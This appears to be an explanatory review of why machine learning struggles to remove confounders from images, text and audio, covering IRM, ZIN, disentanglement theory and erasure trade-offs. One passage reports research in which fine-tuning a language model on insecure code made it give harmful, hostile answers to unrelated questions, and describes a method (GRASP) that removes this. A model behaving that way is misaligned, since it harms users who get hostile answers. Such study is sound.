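# Confounders in text, images and audio: why machine learning struggles to remove them

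## What a confounder is when the input is an image, a text or a recording

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that pair an input, X, with a target, Y, so that the model can predict Y for new inputs. X may be a chest X-ray and Y whether the patient has pneumonia, or X may be a voice clip and Y whether a person or a computer produced the speech. A confounder is another variable, Z, that is related to both X and Y. A common example is the hospital that took the X-ray. Its machines and markers leave traces in the image, and its patients may be sicker or healthier than patients elsewhere, so a model can predict the diagnosis from those traces instead of from the lungs.

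Statisticians have long dealt with confounders, mostly in tables, where each variable has a column. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) gives the example of smoking and life expectancy. Occupation may influence both, so a comparison of smokers with non-smokers mixes the effect of tobacco with the effect of the job. A researcher can correct for this if the data include an occupation column. Otherwise, the researcher might try to infer the job from a person's social media posts. Text, like images, audio and video, is unstructured data. It consists of words, as the others consist of pixels and sound samples, without separate columns for the variables that matter, so the information about occupation is mixed in with everything else the person wrote about.

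### Confounder, spurious correlation and shortcut

In the strict sense, a confounder is a common cause. Z influences both X and Y (X ← Z → Y in a causal diagram), so X and Y move together even if neither affects the other. Epidemiologists traditionally used a looser definition: a variable associated with the exposure under study (smoking, say) and also, among people with the same exposure, with the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain in *On the definition of a confounder* that this is inadequate because controlling for some variables that fit the description adds bias. They instead define a confounder as a member of a set of variables that removes all the bias when an analyst holds them fixed, but would no longer do so if any were dropped.

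Machine-learning papers usually use the word more loosely. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017) defines a confounder as a variable that correlates with both the input features and the label. Some papers also apply the word to the misleading feature itself, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) advises against. The loose use is practical because a classifier fits a correlation equally easily whatever produced it. Even the hospital is a doubtful confounder by the strict definition. It affects the images, but it does not give its patients pneumonia; its pneumonia rate differs because of who lives nearby and who gets a referral. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), a study of clinical notes from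 two institutions, calls its own diagram of the problem "non-causal". In practice, the word covers any variable Z related to X and Y in a way that lets X predict Y through Z, and a common cause is the clearest case.

A spurious correlation is a property of the data. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines it as an attribute A that shifts the odds of a label: P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). A shadow on the lung also fits this formula, even though it is a real sign of disease, so calling a correlation spurious requires a judgement about the task, as Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. In photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, for example, water in the background is spurious if the aim is to classify the bird by its body, but it is the relevant signal if the aim is to classify by habitat.

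*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. A shortcut is part of the trained model, while a spurious correlation is in the data. A model doesn't necessarily learn every spurious correlation in a dataset, so *UNMASK* treats finding the correlations and testing whether a model relies on them as separate tasks. In the X-ray case, the hospital is the confounder, the higher rate of pneumonia among images with one hospital's marker is the spurious correlation, and predicting pneumonia because the marker is present is the shortcut.

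### Three routes into the data

Age affects both the size and appearance of the brain and how often various types of tumour occur, which makes it a common cause of the two. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) uses this example to show why clinical data may differ from the training data when a model is trained on scans of mostly older patients. A model trained to identify the type of tumour could rely on signs of ageing in the surrounding tissue. The association between age and tumour type holds in the population at large, but signs of ageing don't show which type of tumour is in a particular scan.

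**Selection.** The rule for entering a dataset can create a connection between Z and Y even if none exists in the population. Veitch and colleagues imagine a collection of film reviews restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, horror is associated with high ratings inside the collection, whether or not it is outside. Castro and colleagues distinguish filters that depend only on the input or only on the target, which change the mix of examples, from filters that depend on both, which produce an association. In a set of COVID-19 recordings, for example, symptoms can become tied to infection if infected people mostly enrol because they feel ill. In the clinical notes used by Ding and colleagues, annotators found drug abuse in 41.1% of 2,528 notes from one source and 19.8% of 1,877 from the other. The gap probably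 reflects how each site's notes were sampled more than how common drug abuse was there.

Detectors of computer-generated speech learn from a corpus of real and fake recordings. Suppose all the fakes come from two speech generators that save files in the same compressed format. Traces of the compression then mark a recording as fake, but only within that corpus. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) attributes such accidental links to the small number of generating mechanisms in the training data, and notes that they inflate benchmark scores and fail in real-world use. A link can also arise without a common cause. When people record one class differently from the other, the label itself determines which trace the input carries. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) calls this a label-generated feature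 and distinguishes it from both confounding and selection.

The remedy depends on the causal route that links Z to the label Y. Veitch and colleagues prove that a predictor unaffected by Z must satisfy different statistical conditions under different causal structures. When the text causes the label and a common cause links Y and Z, the predictions must be independent of Z across all examples. When the label causes the text, they must be independent of Z only among examples with the same label. Training a model to meet the wrong condition can leave the shortcut in place or discard useful information.

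### Two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 X-rays, and 80% of the images from hospital A show disease, compared with 20% from hospital B. A model that recognises only the hospital labels every image from A "disease" and every image from B "healthy".

| Disease rate at A | Disease rate at B | Accuracy of the hospital-only model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% (as in training) | 80% |
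| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% |

The result in the middle row holds whenever the two rates are equal, not only at 50%, because the model loses at one hospital whatever it gains at the other. The 80% in the top row looks better than it is because it combines 100% accuracy on diseased patients at A and healthy patients at B with 0% on healthy patients at A and diseased patients at B. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy (here 0%), which is the accuracy on the combination of target and confounder that the model handles worst.

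Ordinary training does not steer a model away from this rule, because it rewards only a low average error. Suppose the visible signs of disease, read correctly, give the right answer 75% of the time at either hospital, while the hospital alone gives it 80% of the time. When the two cues conflict, the hospital is more likely to be right, because its odds are 4 to 1 and those of the visible signs are 3 to 1. The most accurate yes-or-no rule for the training mix therefore ignores the lungs.

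The problem remains even with more reliable signs. If the signs are right 90% of the time, the best rule follows them, but the probability of disease still depends on the hospital. The same clear-looking image means a 31% chance of disease at A and a 3% chance at B. Both figures are correct as long as the disease rates stay at 80% and 20%. If both rates change to 50%, the true chance is 10% at each hospital.

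Such a change in how often each label occurs at each value of the confounder is a confounding shift. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023) gives it the form P_train(Y|Z) ≠ P_test(Y|Z). Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, show where the damage enters by splitting the prediction in two. For the parts of the input that have no bearing on Y except through Z, written X′ here,

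P(Y | X′) = Σ_z P(Y | Z = z) · P(Z = z | X′).

The last factor is the model's ability to identify the hospital from the image, which still works after the shift. The factor P(Y | Z) is the disease rate at each hospital, which the model learned in training and is now out of date. A hospital can change its rate just by changing which patients it scans.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), 34.2% of the X-rays from one hospital system were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from another. A network could identify the hospital system for over 99.9% of the images.

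The usual test does not catch this fault. Developers commonly shuffle their data, train on most of it and test on the rest. The test X-rays then come from the same two hospitals at the same rates, so the hospital-only model scores 80% on them as well. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy task in which a simple network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but could only guess when the layout changed, because it had learned location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all fit the original pictures, so testing on more pictures like them cannot show which rule the network learned. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*,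 point out that the validation data developers use to choose among models often contain the same spurious correlation. *Machine learning for medical imaging* recommends test data that match the population the model will serve, and describes testing on a random subset as common practice.

Tan and colleagues tested an arrangement much like the two-hospital one, using text. Their training sets drew on two sources, with positive labels about four times as common in one as in the other, and they varied that ratio in the test data until it reversed. Across five runs of the same training procedure, worst-group accuracy on the original mix did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the reversal. The size of the shift predicted it well, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.86 and 0.97 on three datasets. To run this test, a developer needs a record of which source each text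 came from.

### How adjustment works in a table

Suppose a spreadsheet lists the 2,000 patients, with columns for hospital, diagnosis and whether a radiologist saw a shadow on the lung. An analyst then has three standard ways to estimate how the shadow relates to disease while controlling for hospital.

- **Stratify.** Compare patients with and without a shadow inside hospital A, do the same inside B, and average the two differences according to each hospital's share of patients. Within one hospital the hospital does not vary, so it cannot explain the difference.
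- **Reweight.** Count each healthy patient at A and each diseased patient at B four times. Both hospitals then have 800 diseased and 800 healthy patients in effect, and knowing the hospital no longer helps.
- **Match.** Pair each healthy patient at A with a diseased patient at A, and each diseased patient at B with a healthy one there. This gives 400 balanced pairs and discards the other 1,200 patients.

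Landeiro and Culotta describe a version of stratification for classifiers. During training, the model receives the confounder Z as an extra feature. At prediction time, when Z is unknown, the model computes the probability of the label under each possible value of Z and averages the results, weighting each by how common that value was in training: p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x, z) p(z). When they predicted Twitter users' locations from tweets, with gender as the confounder, this greatly reduced the weight on words associated with gender.

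All of these methods need a label for Z in the training data. The hospital's name may be in a file header, but Landeiro and Culotta note that attributes such as income, age and ethnicity are rarely recorded and hard for people to label. A model can estimate them, but its errors weaken the adjustment.

The methods also need inputs in which Z can vary while the target stays fixed. If A had sent only diseased patients and B only healthy ones, no stratum would allow a comparison, and weighting could not create one. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026), a paper on generating sound and video together, tests this limit in a simulation. When the correlation between the nuisance and the true cause was 0.95 or less, longer training moved the model towards the true cause, because the exceptions to the correlation eventually affected what it learned. When the correlation was exactly 1, longer training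 made the model rely more on the shortcut. The simulation is artificial, and Tan and colleagues saw real text classifiers keep their shortcut throughout training at a much weaker correlation.

A spreadsheet usually meets this second need. Its cells are separate, so an analyst can change "A" to "B" in the hospital column without changing the entry for the shadow. The term p(y|x, z) in the formula above requires that x and z can be varied separately in this way. An X-ray from hospital A already has traces of A in its pixels, so the probability of disease for "this image, but from B" refers to an image that was never taken. Tan and colleagues concede that it may not be possible to separate the features of a text that indicate Y from those associated with Z.

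Adjustment can therefore fail in two ways on unstructured data. The dataset may have no label for the confounder Z, so Z is unmeasured and the analyst has nothing to stratify, weight or match on. Or Z may be labeled but entangled with the target Y, meaning that the same words, pixels or sounds carry both, so changing one affects the other.

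## Why inputs and labels alone do not reveal the confounder

When a dataset has no label for the confounder, an algorithm cannot in general infer one from the inputs and labels, because these do not determine which features are spurious. A network can recognise the hospital from the pixels, but an algorithm given only images and diagnoses has no general way to tell that it should ignore the features that distinguish one hospital from another. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *ZIN*, starting with an example that has only two features.

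### One table, two explanations

Each example has a label Y and two features, X₁ and X₂, each equal to 0 or 1. X₁ matches the label in 75% of examples, and X₂ matches it in 85%. The full distribution is as follows.

| | X₂ matches Y | X₂ does not match Y |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ matches Y | 0.6375 | 0.1125 |
| X₁ does not match Y | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

Half of the examples come from one environment (a subset collected under its own conditions) and half from another, but the dataset does not record each example's environment. One feature has the same relation to the label in both environments, while the other is spurious and its relation to the label varies.

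Suppose the stable feature, X₁, causes the label and matches it 75% of the time in both environments. X₂ is a by-product of the label that matches it 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second, which averages 85%. Since X₂ depends only on the label, its mismatches are unrelated to those of X₁, and the probabilities multiply. Both features match the label with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375, only X₁ matches with probability 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, only X₂ matches with probability 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125, and neither matches with probability 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375.

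In the opposite case, X₂ causes the label and matches it 85% of the time in both environments. X₁ is the by-product and matches the label 80% of the time in the first environment and 70% in the second. The averages are again 75% for X₁ and 85% for X₂, so the four products are the same.

| Environment | X₁ matches (X₁ stable) | X₂ matches (X₁ stable) | X₁ matches (X₂ stable) | X₂ matches (X₂ stable) |
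|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Second | 75% | 90% | 70% | 85% |
| Both pooled | 75% | 85% | 75% | 85% |

An algorithm given only the pooled data must return the same answer under both processes, and that answer is wrong under at least one of them. More data would not help, because the four probabilities are already exact. Entanglement is not the cause either, because the two features have separate columns.

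Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues generalizes the example. Under a mild condition, any distribution of inputs and labels pooled from several environments could also come from a second process, which generates exactly the same data but has at least one of the spurious features in its stable set.

They then tested the example on pictures of handwritten 0s and 1s in red or green, with shape as X₁ and colour as X₂. Shape was the stable feature in one dataset and colour in the other. In the test pictures, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

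| Method | Knows the environments | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the stable feature only | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

In both datasets, ordinary training produced a model that relied on colour, because colour was the more accurate cue. EIIL, the method introduced in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), tries to guess the environments. It trains an ordinary model, divides the examples so that the relation this model relies on varies as much as possible between the groups, and then looks for features that are stable across them. In effect, it discards the cue the first model relied on most. Discarding colour was right in the dataset where it was spurious but wrong in the one where it was the real signal. The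 paper's own experiments had shown the same dependence, since EIIL discovered useful environments only if the first model had focused on the spurious feature.

Researchers call such a built-in preference an inductive bias. It may suit a particular application, but researchers cannot confirm this from the pooled data. Lin and colleagues simulated a spurious correlation that changed over time. In one setting, EIIL's accuracy in the worst test environment was 17%, compared with 57% for ordinary training.

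Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, give a still simpler case. One feature matches the label 80% of the time in both environments, and a second matches it 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. After pooling, both features match it 80% of the time, so swapping them changes nothing. They exclude such cases by assuming that the same feature is the stronger predictor in every environment, and they write that this also resolves the ZIN example. It appears not to, because in the figures above X₂ is the stronger predictor in every environment under both processes. Their method settles the choice with an assistant model that has to pick up the spurious feature, which is much the same bias as EIIL's.

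### Separating the factors in the first place

In an image or a recording, an algorithm must first recover the factors that correspond to X₁ and X₂. Older theory shows that the inputs do not determine these factors either.

Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from mixtures, such as individual voices from several microphone recordings of a crowded room. If each recording is a weighted sum of the sources, ICA can succeed as long as the sources are not Gaussian (bell-shaped). Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998; journal version 1999) proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that if the mixing can be any function, there are always infinitely many solutions.

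Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain this with a construction that Darmois published in 1952. For two observed variables x₁ and x₂, define a new one as

g(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁).

If x₁ is height and x₂ is weight, g is a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. Percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so g is independent of height. Height and g together still determine weight, so they qualify as independent sources. The same steps produce a different pair from any other starting quantity, such as height plus half of weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it "absurd" that, judged by independence alone, any observed variable could be one of the original sources.

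The proof allows any smooth, invertible mixing and treats the examples as independent draws from a single distribution. Changing either assumption can make it possible to recover the sources. Hyvärinen and colleagues review methods that restrict the mixing, for instance to functions close to linear, or use the order of the data in time.

Machine-learning researchers pursue a similar goal called disentanglement, which means finding a representation in which each number follows one factor, such as an object's shape or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that any two or more independent factors can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on all the old ones while their joint distribution stays the same. For example, two independent Gaussian factors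 of equal spread form a round cloud of points. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the cloud unchanged, but each new axis mixes both factors. A model built on the scrambled factors can generate exactly the same images, so even an unlimited supply of images is not enough to identify the true factors.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers could not tell which ones without labels for the factors.

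Locatello and colleagues' theorem concerns arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to the true factors in practice. The theorem also assumes independent factors, whereas a confounder and its target are dependent by definition. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but do not prove one. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) allows factors to influence one another and concludes that there is "no hope" of recovering them from a single dataset of independent draws without further assumptions.

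Even a perfect separation would leave the problem in the ZIN example, because someone must still decide which factor to discard.

### What environments add

IRM did well on both sets of digits because its training pictures were grouped by environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method with an example about cows and camels. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, compared with 90% in another's. When the photographs are pooled, grass is just a strong sign of a cow. When the two sets are kept separate, we can see that the link between grass and cows varies, while the link between a cow's shape and the label stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore criticise the habit of shuffling data before training. The creators of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits, shuffled it so that the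 training and test sets had similar mixes of writers, which removed the evidence of what was stable from one writer to the next.

IRM looks for a representation Φ on which a single classifier w is the best possible one in every environment at once. If R_e is the average error in environment e, the problem is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising R_e(w∘Φ) in every environment e.

When shape is the stable feature in the ZIN example, a classifier that uses colour should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, so no single colour classifier is best in both. A shape classifier should be 75% confident in both, so it meets the constraint.

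An environment label can help reveal a confounder that it does not record. Suppose a collection of X-rays from hospitals A and B records the year of each scan but not the hospital, and that the disease rates at A and B were 80% and 20% in one year and 70% and 30% in the next. Traces of the hospital in the images would then predict disease less well in the second year, which would show that their relationship with disease is unstable.

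The constraint is difficult to optimise, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty that grows when a small change to the classifier would reduce the error in some environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that this practical version can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems, and that it is extremely sensitive to which examples are sampled.

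### How many environments, and how different

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many environments IRM needs. In their model, the label shifts the mean of every feature, by the same amount in every environment for stable features and by an amount that varies between environments for spurious ones. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, the best solution to the IRM problem is the correct predictor if and only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions.

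With too few environments, several unstable features can combine into one that appears stable. Suppose there are two environments and two equally noisy spurious features, background colour and border width. In the first environment, the label shifts colour by 2 units and border width by 1. In the second, it shifts colour by 1 and border width by 2. The sum of the two features therefore shifts by 3 in both environments. A predictor that includes this sum satisfies IRM's constraint and makes fewer training errors than one that uses only the stable features, so IRM selects it. In a third environment where both shifts are 1, the sum shifts by 2 and the predictor is no longer the best one. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more spurious dimensions than environments.

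Their result for nonlinear mixtures is more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that matches the correct one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, and so incurs almost no penalty, but behaves like an ordinarily trained model in any environment sufficiently far from the training ones. If the spurious correlations reverse there, its accuracy can fall almost to zero. This shows that the IRM penalty does not rule out such a predictor, but not that training would find it. Ruling it out would require training environments that roughly cover the conditions of later use, and ordinary training might then do just as well.

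The kind of difference between environments also matters. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that an algorithm can recover hidden causal factors from an unrestricted nonlinear mixture, up to relabelling and rescaling, if the number of factors is known and each factor has two environments with different perfect interventions on it. A perfect intervention sets a factor independently of its usual causes, as when a photographer assigns backgrounds to animals at random. Two hospitals or two countries usually differ in many ways at once, and nobody has set any of the factors at random.

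Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much the environments differ with a quantity γ. For each spurious feature j, they take its expected value given the stable features x and find the gap between the highest and lowest environment, Δ_j(x). Then

γ = √( E[ max_j Δ_j(x)² ] ).

If the environments differ only in the averages of the spurious features, γ is the largest difference in any one average between any two environments. In the linear model that Zhou and colleagues analyse, the label's effect on the spurious features depends on the environment. If the effect is the same in every environment, γ is zero and no amount of data can identify the stable features.

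When γ is above zero, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

n* ∝ k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where d is the number of dimensions, k the number of stable ones and |E| the number of environments. With fewer than half of n*, every method has cases in which its error stays above a fixed level. With more than twice n*, a method exists whose error shrinks as the data grow. Halving γ therefore quadruples the number of examples needed from each environment, while halving the number of environments only doubles it. A few very different hospitals could be worth more than many similar ones.

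In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many examples increased that share from 70% to 100%.

Because γ reflects only the largest difference, it can be high even if some spurious features never change. The formula for n* therefore also requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction. For an unrestricted set of spurious features, this takes at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, the same count Rosenfeld and colleagues reached. Fewer environments can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

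### Recoverable in principle, but not quickly

Zhou and colleagues also show that enough data and sufficiently varied environments may not be enough if computing time is limited. They start from a problem in which the label depends on a hidden combination of a few of the many input columns. Trying every combination finds the right one from a moderate number of examples, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of columns. They assume that no fast algorithm (one whose running time grows polynomially with the problem's size) can solve this problem. They then add one spurious column whose relation to the label varies by environment. The hidden combination is now the stable signal, and a fast algorithm that recovered it would also solve the original problem, contrary to the assumption. The argument needs only two environments.

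The result depends on that assumption, which resembles well-studied conjectures about finding hidden patterns in random data, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive it from them. The result also concerns the worst case, so it does not show that any real collection of images or recordings is this hard. The hard part of the construction is finding the stable signal, since the one spurious column can be identified by its variation.

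In a small simulation with 20 features, 4 of them stable, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as an exhaustive search. But exhaustive search slows down quickly as features are added, because there are 4,845 ways to choose 4 features from 20 and about 41 billion ways to choose 4 from 1,000. Zhou and colleagues also list conditions under which fast methods work. In one, each spurious feature's correlation with the label clearly varies across environments, while the stable features' correlations do not, so a developer can check the features one at a time.

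### Time, place and other side information

If nobody recorded the environments, other information that came with the data, such as the time or place of a photograph, may help to reconstruct them. ZIN, a method by Lin and colleagues, divides the examples into environments using only this auxiliary information, which is what the "Z" stands for, not the confounder. The method searches for the division under which the model's current features look least stable, and trains the model to use features that remain stable under that division.

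They prove that the method identifies the stable features if two conditions hold, and that it fails if either does not:

- Once the stable features are known, the auxiliary variable adds no information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division by the auxiliary variable changes how that feature relates to the label.

The date of an X-ray could fail the first condition. If pneumonia is more common in winter, the date helps predict the diagnosis even after accounting for what is visible in the lungs. In general, an auxiliary variable is unsuitable if it directly causes the label or results from it. The proof also covers only selecting features from a list and combining them linearly, so it does not extend to deep networks that learn their own features from pixels.

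Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise smiling in celebrity photographs, using training data in which smiling was correlated with gender. Their method received up to seven annotations, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses, but no gender labels. Its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as for ordinary training, and rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.0%.

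A second experiment shows the effect of a poorly chosen variable. The task was to identify types of land cover from satellite data, with training locations outside Africa and test locations inside it. Accuracy was 66.1% when the auxiliary variable was location and 62.5% when it was climate. According to Lin and colleagues, climate did worse because it helps to predict land cover itself, which violates the first condition.

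Similarly, Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that the sources in ICA become identifiable if their distributions change enough with an observed variable, such as the time segment, the individual subject in a biomedical study or the country in a survey. The candidate sources must then be independent within every segment, subject or country, which excludes many of the false solutions that fit the pooled data.

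Chen and colleagues object that the two conditions in ZIN are impossible to verify without further assumptions, and that auxiliary information is often unavailable or expensive. The first condition is particularly hard to verify because it refers to the stable features, which the developer is trying to find. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether a date or a location is suitable as auxiliary information.

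### Finding a spurious factor in the weight changes

A pretrained model is another source of outside information, because it has already learned from far more data than the dataset at hand. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to look for spurious factors in language models. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat this as confounding. The people who assembled the dataset asked for code with hidden flaws, as if from a malicious programmer, so every example contained both the coding task and the malicious persona. When Betley and colleagues presented the same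 code as teaching material, the effect did not appear.

The method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model in the usual way and records the change in each weight matrix. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the strongest single pattern in each change. Finally, it discards the fine-tuned model and fine-tunes the original again, removing that pattern from every update. No one has to label the persona or know in advance that it exists.

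The guarantee that the pattern corresponds to the spurious factor rests on three assumptions about how the examples push the weights during training:

- The spurious factor pushes them in the same direction in every example, and only the strength varies.
- The task is complex, so its pushes are spread fairly evenly over many directions.
- The push from the spurious factor is much larger than the average push from the task.

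If u and v are the two directions that make up the strongest pattern, and u_S and v_S are those of the spurious factor, then

|u·u_S| · |v·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2M / (a√r) − (a term that shrinks as the dataset grows).

The left side is 1 when the match is perfect. M is the size of the task's average push, a is the average strength of the spurious push, and r is the number of directions the task is spread over. Suppose r is 25 and the dataset is very large. If the spurious push is ten times the task's, the match is at least 0.96. If the task's push is 2.5 times the spurious one, the guarantee is only that the match is at least 0, which is true of any two patterns. More data would not improve the guarantee, because neither M/a nor r depends on the number of examples.

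Gilligan-Lee and colleagues justify the third assumption by how unexpected the correlation is given the model's earlier training. Most code in that training did not come from malicious programmers, so the persona is unexpected and produces large updates. A natural correlation, meaning one already present in the earlier data, produces small updates because the model already predicts it. They consider it appropriate that the guarantee is lost in such cases, since the method then does not single out a non-spurious factor.

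On the insecure-code task, 59.1% of a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to general questions were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning, or 4.0% excluding incoherent answers. With GRASP both figures were zero, and the model still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3% of the test cases, compared with 93.9% without it. In a second test, fine-tuning a smaller model on financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts moved its answers on unrelated political topics to the right, and GRASP reduced this drift by more than half. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose these datasets because the assumptions plausibly hold for them.

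Many confounders do not meet the third assumption. For example, a model pretrained on ordinary medical data would already have learned the link between age and type of brain tumour. Fine-tuning it on more scans of the same kind would produce no unusually large update for GRASP to detect, although the model could still be relying on age.

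## What removal costs when the confounder overlaps with the target

Even when a developer knows the confounder and has a label for it on every example, removing it can destroy information about the target, because the two may be entangled. Researchers use "entangled" for three different situations, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Three senses of entanglement

The simplest kind of overlap is a correlation in the sample, as when 80% of hospital A's X-rays show disease but only 20% of hospital B's do. Funke, Vicol and colleagues mention keyboards and monitors, which tend to appear in the same photographs, in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021). The two objects occupy different pixels, so a developer can collect or reweight pictures until the correlation disappears.

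A representation can also mix two factors that are separate in the input, so that the same internal values change with both. Correlated training data makes this more likely. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) studied 4,260 models and found that existing methods failed to separate correlated factors. A few labels were enough to correct the representation after training.

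Removal is hardest when a single word or image region carries both the confounder and the target. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) discusses the word "not" in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain a negation, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees one. But deleting "not" from "The differential will not grow" also deletes the reason it contradicts the other sentence. For images, *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021) considers recognising a person's face while hiding their age or gender. The same jawline and skin are evidence of identity, age and gender, so no crop would remove age and leave identity.

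### The price of full erasure

Full erasure means that no probe, however powerful, can read the confounder Z from the representation R. Information theory limits how much R can then reveal about the target Y. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, which is 1 bit for a balanced yes-or-no label. H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. The mutual information I(R;Y) is the amount by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty about Y, and it is zero when the two are independent. Then

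I(R;Y) ≤ I(R;Y,Z) = I(R;Z) + I(R;Y|Z) = I(R;Y|Z) ≤ H(Y|Z).

The first step holds because R carries at least as much information about Y and Z together as about Y alone. The chain rule then splits this joint information into the information R carries about Z and the information R adds about Y once Z is known. Full erasure makes the first term zero. The second cannot exceed H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known.

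If the target Y and the confounder Z are both binary and balanced, and agree with probability p, then H(Y|Z) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). At 80% agreement, at most 0.72 of the original 1 bit of information about Y can remain after Z is removed. The limit falls to 0.47 bits at 90% agreement and 0.08 bits at 99%.

The actual loss is greater. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) derives the exact maximum information about a binary target Y that a representation can keep when it holds none about a binary confounder Z, assuming the input determines both. This maximum is H(Y) − Δ·H(Z), where Δ is the difference between the rates of Y at the two values of Z (60 percentage points for the two hospitals).

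| Y agrees with Z | Upper limit H(Y\|Z) | Exact maximum | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.40 bits | 70% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.20 bits | 60% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.02 bits | 51% |

A prediction that is independent of the hospital must be positive equally often at A and B, even though 80% of patients at A and 20% at B have the disease. If it is positive for half of the patients at each, it misses at least 30 diseased patients in every 100 at A and raises at least 30 false alarms in every 100 at B. A different shared rate can shift errors from one hospital to the other but cannot reduce the total. Under this constraint, the accuracy of a model that reads every X-ray perfectly would therefore drop from 100% to 70%, below the 80% of a model that recognises only the hospital.

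The loss, Δ·H(Z), is smaller when one group is small. If hospital B supplied only 5% of the images, the loss would be 0.17 bits instead of 0.60. Zhao and colleagues explain that a classifier can then achieve independence by making more errors on the smaller group. Conversely, they prove that a representation that keeps everything about Y must reveal at least I(Y;Z) about the confounder, because knowing the diagnosis helps predict the hospital. This minimum is 0.28 bits at 80% agreement and 0.92 bits at 99%.

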